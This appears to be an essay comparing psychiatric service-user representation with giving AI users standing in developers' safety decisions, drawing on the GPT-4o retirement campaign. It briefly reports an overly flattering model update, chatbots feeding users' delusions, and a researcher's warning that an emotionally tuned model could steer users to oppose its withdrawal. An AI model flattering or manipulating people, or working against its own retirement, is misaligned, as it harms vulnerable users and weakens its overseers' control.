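# Psychiatric user representation as a precedent for giving AI users standing in developers' safety decisions

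## What the comparison claims and the background it needs

In mental health care, user representation means that some people who use or have used psychiatric services speak for others on the bodies that plan, run or review those services. The practice spread in Britain and the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, when patients and former patients won seats on planning bodies, set up councils to take collective concerns to hospital managers, and gained advocacy systems with legal powers. The question is whether that history is a precedent for giving people who use AI systems a recognised place, which they now lack, in the safety decisions of the companies that build those systems.

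Psychiatry long treated its patients as unfit to judge their own care, and the attitude persists. Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen (2024), in *Persons or Data Points?*, point out that institutions often justify harmful care by depicting people with a diagnosis as lacking capacity or rationality. Yet to receive federal mental health money, each US state must have a planning council that reviews its mental health plan and services and includes people who use those services, according to the US Surgeon General's *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements*. AI users face no general presumption of incompetence, and ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, alone had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied users who campaigned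 to keep one of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o, and found that many complained they had no stable channel for telling the company, before a major decision, how it would affect them.

The argument that AI users can gain representation because psychiatric patients did, despite being the harder case, works only if doubts about competence were the patients' main obstacle and they had no advantages that AI users lack. AI users also face doubts about their competence. Wu notes that OpenAI counted a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The users most attached to GPT-4o could therefore be told that their attachment was part of the problem, much as ward staff might read a patient's objection to treatment as a symptom.

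The psychiatric user movement began in the United States in the 1970s as a protest by former patients of mental hospitals. They formed separate groups, with names such as the Insane Liberation Front, which met in homes and churches and opposed involuntary commitment. Some American activists called themselves "consumers", a word that suggests reform from within. Others rejected it because they thought patients had no real power to choose, and preferred "survivor", meaning someone who had survived oppression in the mental health system. The usual British term is "service user". In England the movement grew quickly in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the National Survivor User Network's *On Our Own Terms* (2021), and members of its groups supported each other, campaigned and took part in official decisions.

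A frontier developer is a company that builds and deploys the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety decisions are its choices about releasing, restricting, changing or withdrawing a model, and about how the model behaves when someone could come to harm. OpenAI has had to make four different kinds of safety decision in a short time. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. It has had to set a rule for conversations about suicide, which became urgent after Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, took his own life in April 2025 and his family sued. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) explain in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* that this choice is hard because a model that keeps talking with a distressed user may contribute to a harmful outcome, while one that refuses to engage may leave that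 person without support. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 on about two weeks' notice. Finally, it responded to an incident in April 2025 by rolling back an update that had made GPT-4o overly flattering and agreeable.

Withdrawing a model can be both a product decision and a safety decision. OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because of low use, with only 0.1 per cent of users still choosing it on a given day, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). But the model's tendency to please people was also a safety concern. For now, the developer alone decides how to classify a withdrawal.

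### Voice and standing

Voice is the chance to be heard, though the listener has no duty to act or even reply. The economist Albert Hirschman, on whom Wu draws, used the word in 1970 for one of two basic responses to an organisation whose performance is getting worse. The other is exit, which means leaving. Standing is a recognised right to take part in a decision or to challenge it, and the decision-maker cannot withdraw that right at will. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for the right to bring a case in court.

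The GPT-4o case shows the difference between voice and standing. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had brought the model back "after hearing clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users". These paying customers had voice, and OpenAI acted on it. Six months later the company retired the model, and the earlier reversal had given users no right to take part in that decision. By contrast, a state that receives federal mental health funds puts that money at risk if it removes the service users from its planning council, even if it dislikes what they say.

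Standing gives user representatives a continuing right to take part in decisions, but it does not guarantee influence. They can lose every vote, while a large group without standing can still force a reversal. The World Health Organization's guidance on mental health law has moved toward giving users standing. *Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation* (2026) finds that the 2006 version treated user involvement as a limited, largely procedural supplement, while the 2023 version treats it as an entitlement. *Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar demand in AI governance. It examines the bodies that set technical protocols for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Anyone may comment on a change proposed at these bodies, but membership tier determines who decides. The paper calls for formal standing for user representatives and a way to challenge outcomes on grounds of harm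 to users.

### Ladders and levels of participation

The best-known scale of participation comes from city planning. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. It draws on three American federal programmes: urban renewal, anti-poverty work, and Model Cities, a scheme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods.

| Rung | Group | What citizens get |
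|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | Seats on rubber-stamp committees that officials use to engineer support |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Activities meant to cure them of their supposed faults |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | News from officials, usually one-way |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that their views will count |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A place from which to advise, while officials keep the right to decide |
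| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Shared planning and decisions under negotiated rules |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | A majority of seats, or a veto |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Full charge of policy and management |

The second rung, "therapy", is especially relevant to psychiatry because Arnstein meant the word almost literally. She had in mind mental health experts who mistook powerlessness for illness and ran group therapy under the name of citizen involvement. In one of her examples, a baby died after a hospital doctor sent the father home with instructions to feed it sugar water. When the father complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, the board invited him to sessions on child care instead of investigating the hospital. A developer that responded to complaints about a model only with advice on healthy use would be on the same rung.

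On Arnstein's ladder, partnership begins when the two sides have settled ground rules that are "not subject to unilateral change". In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation held five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee, and no plan could go to the city council until officials had negotiated any differences with the organisation. The residents had both standing and real bargaining power. The ladder measures how much power people have, while standing concerns how secure their place is, so an arrangement can rate well on one and badly on the other. For example, if a statute gives a service user a seat on an advisory council, officials cannot revoke that right, but Arnstein would still call the arrangement placation if the officials alone decide.

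Arnstein admitted that her ladder was a simplification, that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and that there might be 150 rungs in reality. She also expected demands of this kind to reach big business next. *The Right to AI* (2025) has since applied the ladder to AI and places users on the "informing" or "consultation" rungs at best. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many supposedly participatory projects consist of surveys, one-off consultations or transparency reports that create no enforceable right of influence.

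*Service user involvement in mental health service commissioning, development and delivery* (Ezaydi, Sheldon and colleagues, 2023) describes a ladder for mental health services published by the National Co-production Advisory Group. Coercion and education are at the bottom, and feedback through surveys and consultations is in the middle. Co-production is at the top, with users and professionals designing or running a service as equal partners. This corresponds roughly to the sixth rung of Arnstein's ladder. The newer ladder has no equivalent of her top two rungs, where citizens hold the majority or run everything, so a survivor who wanted services free of professionals altogether could complain that it leaves out that option.

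Ezaydi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of involvement: own care, service and policy. At the first, patients take part in decisions about their own treatment. At the second, representatives help to shape how a hospital or clinic works, and at the third, they help to shape legislation and health policy. AI users already have some involvement at the first level, since they can choose among models and adjust settings. Safety decisions mostly belong to the second, because one rule governs everybody who uses the product, although a rule that covers a billion people has the reach of a national policy. A service-level decision can also override a user's own choice. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked.

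### When a past case counts as a precedent

No published work seems to have compared the institutional history of psychiatric representation with the safety decisions of AI developers. The closest work concerns AI in mental health. Skorburg and colleagues worry that research using sensors and machine learning will turn patients into sources of data just as they are gaining a say in how researchers study them. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) proposes that peers, people with experience of mental illness who support others, should govern the models that peer-run services use, not just test them. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* (2026) calls for target users to have a role in AI governance alongside clinicians and developers. Those who write about AI users in general draw on other precedents. Wu uses research on platforms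 and software, and *Agentic AI* uses internet standards bodies. *Cripping AI* (2026) discusses the culture that mental health communities have built around their own experience and remarks that AI development has yet to incorporate such perspectives.

There is thus no received version of the argument to defend or attack. It might go like this:

1. People who used psychiatric services gained standing in decisions about those services, and this did some good.
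2. Certain features of their situation made that possible.
3. AI users share each of those features, or something else could do the same work.
4. So AI users could gain standing in developers' safety decisions, and this would do some good.

The first premise is open to doubt. In *PPI in psychiatry and the problem of knowledge*, Rose and Beresford (2023) judge that patient and public involvement in psychiatric research ultimately failed and left the people involved "tinkering at the edges". They are writing about research rather than the running of services, but in either setting users can win a place without changing anything with it. The second premise is causal, so the comparison can leave out features that merely accompanied the movement. For the same reason, resemblance alone counts for little, and the fact that both groups are called "users" is not evidence for the comparison.

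Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Its words "or something else could do the same work" matter because a feature missing from the new case may be replaceable. Arnstein's Philadelphia residents did not have to raise their own budget. The city's Model Cities agency paid their organisation more than $20,000 a month under a subcontract, and the organisation used the money to hire its own organisers and planners. A funder can threaten to stop paying, but the example shows that a poor constituency can still have funding.

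Six parts of the psychiatric case need checking in this way. The constituency is the group that representatives speak for and answer to. Money pays for the representatives' time and for independent advice. Obligation is whatever makes the institution listen when it would rather not, and selection is how particular people get the seats. Effect is what changes as a result, and scope is the range of decisions open to the representatives. Arnstein had already named several of these in writing that partnership works best when leaders are accountable to an organised base that has funds to pay them and the means to hire and fire its own experts. Pressure also mattered, since only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to a significant degree, and in all but one of those cities angry citizens brought the city to negotiate.

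The common objection to the precedent is that AI users lack the collective identity and funding that the psychiatric movement had. This is an objection to the third premise, as it applies to constituency and money. People who raise it usually argue only that these things are absent, but they also need to show that nothing could replace them. Scope may be a more serious difficulty, because a planning council can review a state's plan over several meetings, while a developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model already in use may have only hours to act.

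## How psychiatric patients became an organised and funded constituency

People who object that AI users lack the psychiatric movement's identity and money rarely ask when the movement acquired them. If former patients had built a large, well-funded movement before any official body gave them a seat, AI users are far from having a comparable one. But if the movement was small and poor until officials began inviting its members and paying for its work, they are requiring more of AI users than anyone required of psychiatric patients.

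### American groups, 1970 to 1985

Modern patients' groups in the United States began on the two coasts. *The Ex-Patients' Movement*, a history written around 1990 by Judi Chamberlin, one of the movement's founders, lists the Insane Liberation Front in Portland, Oregon (1970), the Mental Patients' Liberation Project in New York and the Mental Patients' Liberation Front in Boston (both 1971), and the Network Against Psychiatric Assault in San Francisco (1972). Most of their members were poor. One early member of the New York group had undergone shock treatment at Bellevue Hospital when he was six. In Mad in America's *The History and Future of Our Psychiatric Survivor Movement*, he recalls joining as soon as he read in an alternative newspaper that the group planned a protest at Bellevue. Within a few weeks he was speaking for the group on local radio.

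The groups kept in touch through a newspaper and an annual conference. *Madness Network News*, which began in San Francisco in 1972, relied on subscriptions that paid for printing and postage but not wages. About fifty people attended the first Conference on Human Rights and Psychiatric Oppression at the University of Detroit in 1973. A sympathetic psychology professor who co-sponsored the conference had proposed calling it "The Rights of the Mentally Disabled", but the former patients rejected that title as stigmatising.

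Both the newspaper and the conference began with non-patients taking part and ended up under the sole control of former patients. Chamberlin attributes this partly to principle, since patients, like black and women's groups, wanted to define their own experience. Excluding non-patients also had a practical purpose, because in mixed groups a handful of them almost always took over the leadership and the group's aims shrank from liberation to reform. Closed meetings also suited consciousness-raising, a method from the women's movement in which members compare their life stories to find out which of their troubles they share. People whose doctors had told them that their problems lay inside them found that others had gone through the same things. Chamberlin gives the example of a reporter who meets a group's representatives with disbelief or remarks about their mental state. In earlier years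 the group might have disbanded, but once it had learned to recognise discrimination, it could complain to the reporter's superior.

In 1978 Chamberlin, who had once been kept in hospital against her will, published *On Our Own*. The book described the mental health system from the inside for ordinary readers, and extended the idea of self-help to whole services run by former patients. *Consumer/Survivor-Operated Self-Help Programs* (Van Tosh and del Vecchio, 2000), a review for the US government of the movement and its federally funded projects, calls the book a milestone. It brought many people into the movement, and *Still fighting* (New Politics) describes it as "a kind of bible" for the activists.

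The movement split in the 1980s as federal money arrived. In June 1985 the National Institute of Mental Health paid for the first national conference of consumers and survivors, Alternatives '85 in Baltimore. About 400 people came, according to Van Tosh and del Vecchio, eight times as many as had gone to Detroit. Two months later the older conference met for the last time, in Burlington, Vermont. Chamberlin writes that a group of "consumers", who may have seen the liberation outlook as a threat, helped to end the conference, while some extreme radicals opposed any form of organisation. *Madness Network News* folded the following year, after its volunteers had worn themselves out.

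Opponents of all forced treatment founded what became the National Association of Psychiatric Survivors in 1985 to resist the drift toward consumerism. The Oskar Diethelm Library's *Patient Advocacy and Liberation* explains that the word "survivor" also drew a parallel with survivors of the Holocaust. The rival National Mental Health Consumers' Association wanted to improve the system. According to Everett's *Something is Happening* (1994), survivors saw consumers as dupes, while consumers thought that loud, rude criticism only delayed reform. Both associations later disbanded, but the disagreement continued.

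### English networks, 1986 to 1992

In Britain, too, patients organised before they had money. Mental Patients' Unions appeared in the 1970s, and some opened unfunded "crash pads" for people in crisis, according to Understanding Voices' *The roots of peer support*. Many people, though, date the modern British movement from Survivors Speak Out, which the poet Peter Campbell co-founded in 1986, according to a tribute to him in Asylum (2022). NSUN's *On Our Own Terms*, which Jan Wallcraft and colleagues first published in 2003, records that British groups first met Dutch and American ones at a conference in 1985.

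Campbell's account of the early meetings, relayed in the blog post *More Survivor History* (2012), describes four gatherings in two years at a retreat community in the New Forest, with about twenty people at each. In 1987 Survivors Speak Out ran the first national gathering of service users, at Edale. Like the American groups, Survivors Speak Out started with non-patient allies among its members and later reduced their role. At its peak it had 950 members.

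Mindlink, a network of service users inside the mental health charity Mind, began in 1987. Mind provided most of its money, which by 2001 paid for two staff. Mindlink's members elected an advisory panel and commented on Mind's policies. People close to such networks called the arrangement a mixed blessing, because it brought users together but required them to stay within the parent charity's guidelines. Mindlink's co-ordinator also had to keep together members who found it too timid and others who complained that it was "ruffling too many feathers".

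The UK Advocacy Network, founded in 1992, was a federation of patients' councils, user forums and advocacy groups. Only groups led by users could vote. By the time of the survey more than 270 groups had joined, and the network had a manager and four part-time workers. Most of its money came from a Department of Health grant.

In 2001, Wallcraft and her colleagues, who had all used mental health services, tried to count all the user groups in England. They sent a questionnaire to every group they could find and received 318 valid replies, a response rate of 35.5 per cent. Deciding what counted as a user group was hard. One man assured them that his group was user-run, but when they asked whether the users had the power to make decisions, he answered, "Don't be ridiculous, they're all mad". They excluded dozens of groups that users did not lead.

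The groups that remained were small. About 59 per cent had fewer than 100 people on their mailing lists, and 42 per cent had fewer than 50. More than half of full-group meetings drew five to fourteen people. Together the 318 groups had about 9,000 members. The figures exclude groups that did not reply and are least reliable for Black and minority ethnic groups, only a tenth of which responded.

### What members had in common

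Everett uses the sociologist Anthony Oberschall's definition of a social movement, which requires an "us" who are badly off and a "them" who caused it. Psychiatric patients met both conditions, because they had been through locked wards, forced injections and electroconvulsive treatment, and could name the profession responsible. Everett also finds a sense of betrayal in their stories, because the people who did these things had promised to help. The threat of compulsion still united people long after the old asylums had begun to close. One English interviewee told Wallcraft and colleagues that compulsory treatment orders were, ironically, what most united the movement.

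Some psychiatric patients organised while still in hospital, so Everett's account of how patients came to protest together cannot be the whole explanation. She argues that the extremes of asylum life drove people apart, and that patients could protest together only after governments had emptied the hospitals. But at Boston State Hospital, patients met weekly in a rights group with the help of the Mental Patients' Liberation Front, and many of the seven patients who sued in 1975 over forced treatment had belonged to it. Their case won a limited right to refuse psychiatric drugs in Massachusetts, although Chamberlin reports that officials and courts went on to override most refusals.

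Former patients met at drop-in centres and at professional conferences, where activists who had come to argue with psychiatrists got to know people from distant cities. Much of what they did together had little to do with official decisions. In the English survey, 79 per cent of groups offered self-help and mutual support, while 38 per cent campaigned. Members visited each other in hospital, filled in benefit forms together and went on outings. Some people who were so heavily medicated that they fell asleep at their first meeting later went to college.

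Stigma united those who joined but kept many others away. Chamberlin points out that anyone who could pass as "normal" had good reason not to identify publicly as a former mental patient. An Asian interviewee in England said that people in Asian communities still did not want to admit to having a mental health problem, and thought those communities needed a different way of working. Members sometimes disagreed about who belonged. Some activists told others that they were not proper users because they had never been treated by force. One person relied on services to stay alive but felt that "you're not meant to say that".

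Wallcraft and colleagues asked 70 people whether they felt part of the movement. The "ordinary members" were on a group's mailing list but not especially active in it.

| Respondents | Yes | No | Unsure or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Group officers | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| National figures | 23 | 5 | 1 |

Forty of the 52 officers and national figures felt that they belonged, against eight of the 18 ordinary members. The samples are small, and the researchers chose interviewees for variety rather than at random. But the gap probably understates the distance between activists and everyone else, since even the ordinary members had joined a group, which most people who use mental health services had not. Chamberlin wrote around 1990 that most patients and ex-patients had probably never heard of the national organisations, and the historian Nancy Tomes notes in *From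 outsiders to insiders* (2011) that most people treated by specialist services still call themselves patients. The leaders' strong collective identity did not extend to the millions they spoke for, who shared at most a similar experience.

### Where the money came from

For most of their first decade the American groups had almost no outside money. Some members objected to taking it on principle, and those who wanted it found few funders. Foundations that paid for community organising did not think of former patients as a community. Groups seldom asked state mental health departments, because these ran the hospitals where members had been patients, and the departments they did ask doubted that former patients could run anything. In Canada, the Mental Patients' Association in Vancouver opened a drop-in centre and residences within months of its founding in 1971. No comparable project opened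 in the United States until the late 1970s, a delay Chamberlin attributes largely to lack of funds.

Federal support came through the Community Support Program, a small division of the National Institute of Mental Health. In the 1980s it paid for a monthly conference call among activists around the country, a manual on self-help and the Alternatives conferences, which drew nearly 2,000 people by 1991. Its largest commitment was to trial projects that former patients would run. In 1988 it awarded more than $1.2 million to fourteen of them, an average of about $86,000 each. Van Tosh and del Vecchio report that grants for these projects totalled nearly $5 million between 1987 and 1992. They also cite an estimate that 4 million Americans had a severe mental illness in 1992, so the grants over the whole period came to little more than a dollar per person.

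According to the *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements*, 46 state mental health departments were also funding self-help groups and agencies by 1993. They funded 567 in total, including groups for patients' relatives. Some drop-in centres opened one night a week with volunteer staff, while others had over $150,000 a year and opened every day. The few organisations with more than $500,000 a year got most of their money from government.

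Activists argued about whether to take this money. Opponents feared co-option, while supporters replied that as taxpayers they were entitled to a share. Each side could cite what later happened to the projects. The Vancouver association began as a radical organisation but gradually filled with professionally trained staff. The Ruby Rogers Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which dates from the early 1970s, remained under its users' control.

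English groups depended mostly on local public bodies. In the 2001 survey, 77 per cent of groups had some funding. Annual amounts ranged from £35 to £360,000, but most were below £40,000, so some groups could afford little more than postage while others could employ a full-time worker. Local authorities funded 44 per cent of the groups, health authorities 31 per cent, charitable trusts 31 per cent and NHS trusts about 20 per cent. Some groups drew on several sources, and most had to reapply every year.

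Slightly more than half of the groups had a paid worker, and those groups were far more likely to have premises and to take part in official consultations. Nearly four in ten groups said that the benefits system made it hard to pay members for their time, because earning anything could put members' benefits at risk. One group therefore paid nobody more than £15 a week.

The groups often got their money from the local bodies they existed to criticise. *Subjectivity, Citizenship and Mental Health* (2021), a history by members of the British movement, concludes that heavy reliance on money from within the psychiatric system limited the movement's independence, and that survivor-led organisations never received nearly as much funding as traditional charities.

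Drug companies were a more divisive source of money. They had been offering it to English groups for some years when Wallcraft and colleagues asked 60 people whether taking it was acceptable. Ten said yes, 28 said no and 22 said that it depended on the circumstances. Ordinary members were more willing to accept the money (five of fifteen) than officers and national figures (five of 45). People in favour argued that the companies had grown rich on drugs that patients took and should give something back. One opponent compared it to "taking money from the devil". Others objected, more practically, that no group could be objective about medication, or about the alternatives to it, while a drug company funded it.

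Those with views in between wanted conditions on the funding. One would take a drug company's money only under a written agreement that left the group free to campaign against the company's drugs. Another, who was filling in grant applications for a group of refugees, admitted that an offer of £20,000 would be hard to refuse because of the good it could do. An AI developer that paid for a user group would be in much the same position as these companies, since the group would be judging its funder's product.

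### Whether the movement or the official role came first

In *The patient as a policy factor* (2006), Tomes presents officials' growing attention to patients' views as largely "a consequence, not a cause" of the restructuring of the mental health system. She doubts that patients won their influence mainly by campaigning for it. Governments had emptied the big hospitals without providing enough care outside them. As this failure became obvious and budgets stayed tight, officials looked for low-cost remedies, including self-help.

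Former patients were an unlikely interest group, as Tomes explains in *From outsiders to insiders*. Their disability was heavily stigmatised, they depended on fragile services, and they often criticised the professionals who might have been their allies. But they benefited from trends that began elsewhere, including the consumer health and disability rights movements. Above all, during a brutal downsizing they gained a hearing that they had been unable to get in "more prosperous, settled times".

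Chamberlin describes how activists packed the public hearings of the President's Commission on Mental Health in the late 1970s. The commission's 1978 report acknowledged that groups like theirs were forming all over the country. The activists then demanded places at the Community Support Program's conferences, where professionals vastly outnumbered them. In her account, their presence forced the programme to recognise that it should fund projects run by patients, which nobody would have considered if they had not insisted.

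The two accounts can be reconciled. Tomes explains why officials became willing to listen, and Chamberlin explains how patients had come to be organised by then. The dates fit both accounts. Patients had been organising for about fifteen years before the federal government paid for a national conference, which suggests that pressure alone achieved little. But when the money did arrive, there were already groups to receive it. Chamberlin's claim that nothing would have happened without the activists is a participant's judgement, and there is no obvious way to test it.

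Tomes's thesis poses the bigger problem of the two for the AI comparison. She warns that the downsizing of psychiatric hospitals has few parallels, even in American health care. If patients were listened to because a shrinking system needed cheap help, AI developers, whose business is growing fast, have no comparable reason to listen to users.

Wallcraft and colleagues found that 75 per cent of the groups they surveyed in England dated from the previous ten years. They thought this seemed to confirm the strong effect of the NHS and Community Care Act 1990, which required services to involve users in planning. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the official role came first, because only groups that still existed in 2001 could answer the questionnaire. The researchers kept finding dissolved groups on the lists they worked from, and if groups tend to be short-lived, most of those in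 a survey will be recent whenever it is done.

If people had founded the same number of groups every year for decades, and 13 per cent of existing groups had closed each year, a survey would have found 50 per cent of the surviving groups to be under five years old, 75 per cent under ten and 88 per cent under fifteen. The real figures were similar, at 42, 75 and 89 per cent. There may well have been a boom after 1990, but because nobody knows the true closure rate, the ages of the surviving groups cannot establish it.

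Activists' recollections are better evidence, and they support both explanations. One told the researchers that the movement had only begun to think about its ideology and direction in the mid-1980s when "suddenly BANG – service user involvement came along". Another credited the anger of the founders, who fought until there were too many of them to ignore. A third said that there would have been no patients' council without a general manager who liked the idea. *Subjectivity, Citizenship and Mental Health* adds that right-wing governments' talk of consumer rights in public services from the late 1970s created opportunities for service users, even though they were asking for something different. Gallagher's *From Mental Patient to Service User* (2017) similarly finds that the movement in Scotland formed through an interplay of government practice from above and patients' resistance from below.

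Official involvement also made the movement less united. Several English interviewees said the national networks had been stronger in the late 1980s, before consultation, training work and paid jobs drew their members away. Local groups multiplied while Survivors Speak Out declined. The older American conference had similarly collapsed the year the federal one began.

Psychiatric patients therefore had a shared identity before they had a formal role, but they had very little money. In 1986, when Congress passed the law that led to state planning councils, American activists had fifteen years of meetings, a newspaper and a body of shared argument behind them, but the federal government had provided little more than a conference and some technical assistance. Grants for their own projects came later. In England, Survivors Speak Out was four years old when Parliament passed the 1990 Act, and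 the UK Advocacy Network, which had a government grant, followed two years after the Act. Those who object that AI users have no funding are therefore asking for something the psychiatric movement also lacked at the start. The objection that AI users have no shared identity is harder to dismiss. Only a committed minority of patients ever shared the movement's identity, but they had forced treatment in common and kept going for years with almost no money.

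## Whether people who use AI systems can form a constituency

Before psychiatric patients formed a movement, many of them had lived on the same wards under the same rules, where they could see what staff did to other patients. People mostly use chatbots alone. If a chatbot starts to encourage a user's delusion, or stops talking in the way the user depended on, the user cannot easily tell whether the same thing has happened to anyone else.

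AI users are also numerous, and their number is growing so fast that they have little history in common. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million individual subscribers. By early November it had 1.2 billion weekly users, up 200 million in two months, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) on the Chinese news site IT之家. A month later OpenAI said that over 100 million people were paying for it, as DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Roughly a quarter of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week of December cannot have been weekly users in February, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o.

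### Why large groups organise less readily

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. He considered goods that benefit everybody in a group, including members who did nothing to obtain them. Suppose that such a good is worth V to the whole group and v to one member, and that it costs C to obtain. A member who paid the whole cost alone would gain only if v > C, or equivalently if

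v / V > C / V

The member's share of the total benefit must therefore be worth more than the cost. In a small group, one person may have a large enough share. In what Olson called a latent group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so each member does better by leaving the work to others. Olson thought such a group would organise only if someone compelled its members to contribute or offered them "selective incentives", benefits that only participants receive.

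Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a million users would each pay $50 to keep a model, and a successful campaign would cost $200,000. The model is worth $50 million to the users as a group, 250 times the cost of the campaign. But if an evening's work by one user raises the chance of success by one in a million, that user's expected return is 0.005 cents. Suppose instead that ten patients in one town would each pay $5,000 to avoid forced injections. If an evening's work by one patient raises their chance of success by one percentage point, that patient's expected return is $50.

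Olson's argument works best when members divide a fixed benefit, because each share shrinks as the group grows. Keeping a model available is different, since one person's access barely reduces anyone else's. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell argued that large groups can be more likely to obtain goods of this kind. A larger group is more likely to include enough people with an unusually strong interest to act without waiting for the rest. Their argument suggests that a billion AI users will produce some small and very committed groups, while nearly everyone else takes no part.

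Selective incentives also favour small groups. Most English patients' groups offered mutual support, which people could receive only by taking part. If an online campaign to save a model succeeds, everyone gets the model back, including people who didn't support the campaign.

### Campaigns to get a model back

In February 2023 Luka, the maker of the AI companion app Replika, removed the companions' ability to take part in erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research which found that users experienced the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed. They wanted the old behaviour back, and in March Luka restored it for people who had signed up before February. This satisfied the users with most reason to protest but left newer users without the feature. No lasting users' organisation seems to have resulted.

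The campaign to keep GPT-4o is probably the largest that AI users have mounted over a single model. Its only success was the model's return in August 2025. After that, supporters asked for less and less, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 recounts in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). When OpenAI began moving emotional conversations to another model in September 2025, supporters petitioned the company to stop. In February 2026 they asked it to publish GPT-4o's weights, the trained numbers that would let others run the model.

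In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation repeated the request for the weights. It pointed out that OpenAI itself had assessed GPT-4o as a low risk for cyber attacks, biological threats and autonomous behaviour. Those ratings do not cover emotional dependence, the main worry of the model's critics. The coalition added that if OpenAI had not decided whether to publish the weights, it could at least promise not to delete them. By October OpenAI had not responded.

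Three days before OpenAI retired the model, campaigners in the #keep4o movement issued the *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). They demanded access to the model, its weights and a signed apology, and threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions on 13 February. OpenAI went ahead with the retirement that day. The release gave a Gmail address for contact and mentioned no funder or paid staff.

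| What supporters did | How many | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the main petition, by October 2026 | 23,930 people | 量子位 |
| Posted under #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 accounts | Wu |
| Wrote testimonials for an online archive | More than 1,070 testimonials | #keep4o movement |
| Answered the campaign's survey | 604 people | #keep4o movement |
| Held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, 28 February 2026 | Thirty-odd people | 量子位 |

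The main petition has about one signature for every 50,000 weekly users of ChatGPT, and far fewer people did anything that took more effort than signing it. But the psychiatric movement also started small, with early gatherings of about twenty to fifty people.

The number of people who still used GPT-4o is in dispute. OpenAI put daily use at 0.1 per cent but did not say which users it was counting. If it meant all 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people used the model. The #keep4o movement objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose GPT-4o. On that reading, the 900,000 were roughly 1.5 per cent of paying users, counting both individual and business accounts. If OpenAI meant 0.1 per cent of paying users, there were about 60,000. Even the lower figure is several times the roughly 9,000 members of English patients' groups in the 2001 survey, so GPT-4o had enough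 users for a movement, but few of them organised.

Those who did campaign had different reasons. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Only 6 per cent did both. A writer who had spent months learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o and a person who thought of it as a friend could campaign together, but OpenAI might be able to satisfy the writer with a better model.

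Wu had a language model sort the campaign's posts by the demands they contained. Campaigners wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46 per cent of the posts that contained a demand, and they wanted access to GPT-4o in 42 per cent. They opposed interference with the model's behaviour in about 21 per cent and objected to how others portrayed its users in 13 per cent. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1 per cent. Wu has not finished checking how reliable this sorting is, so small differences between the categories mean little.

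OpenAI did respond to users' preferences, though it gave them no part in the decision. It wrote that their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways of adjusting ChatGPT's tone. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, had already promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it had released for as long as the company exists, 量子位 reports. GPT-4o's supporters now ask OpenAI for something close to this as a minimum.

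The campaigners have also produced their own evidence, but it is weaker than they make it sound. In their survey, 47 per cent of people who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid said their therapists viewed this positively. But the campaign ran the survey itself, and people who had benefited from the model had the most reason to answer. The press release also cites Lai as proof that the protest was a predictable reaction to coercion. But Lai found only an association, and the most striking figure, that 52 per cent of posts using strongly coercive language also made rights-based claims, comes from just 31 posts.

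A more troubling concern is that a company could create a constituency for its product through training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. The warning should be taken seriously, but it doesn't justify disqualifying everyone who misses GPT-4o, since some users had practical reasons for wanting it that had nothing to do with affection.

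### Support groups and bereaved families

Other people have organised because a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, founded the Human Line Project in 2025 while a relative was in hospital, as Patriquin recounts in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*. According to WAER (2026), the relative had become convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks. The project runs a support group for people who have been through what its members call "spirals", meaning delusions, crises or unhealthy attachments that develop during intense chatbot use.

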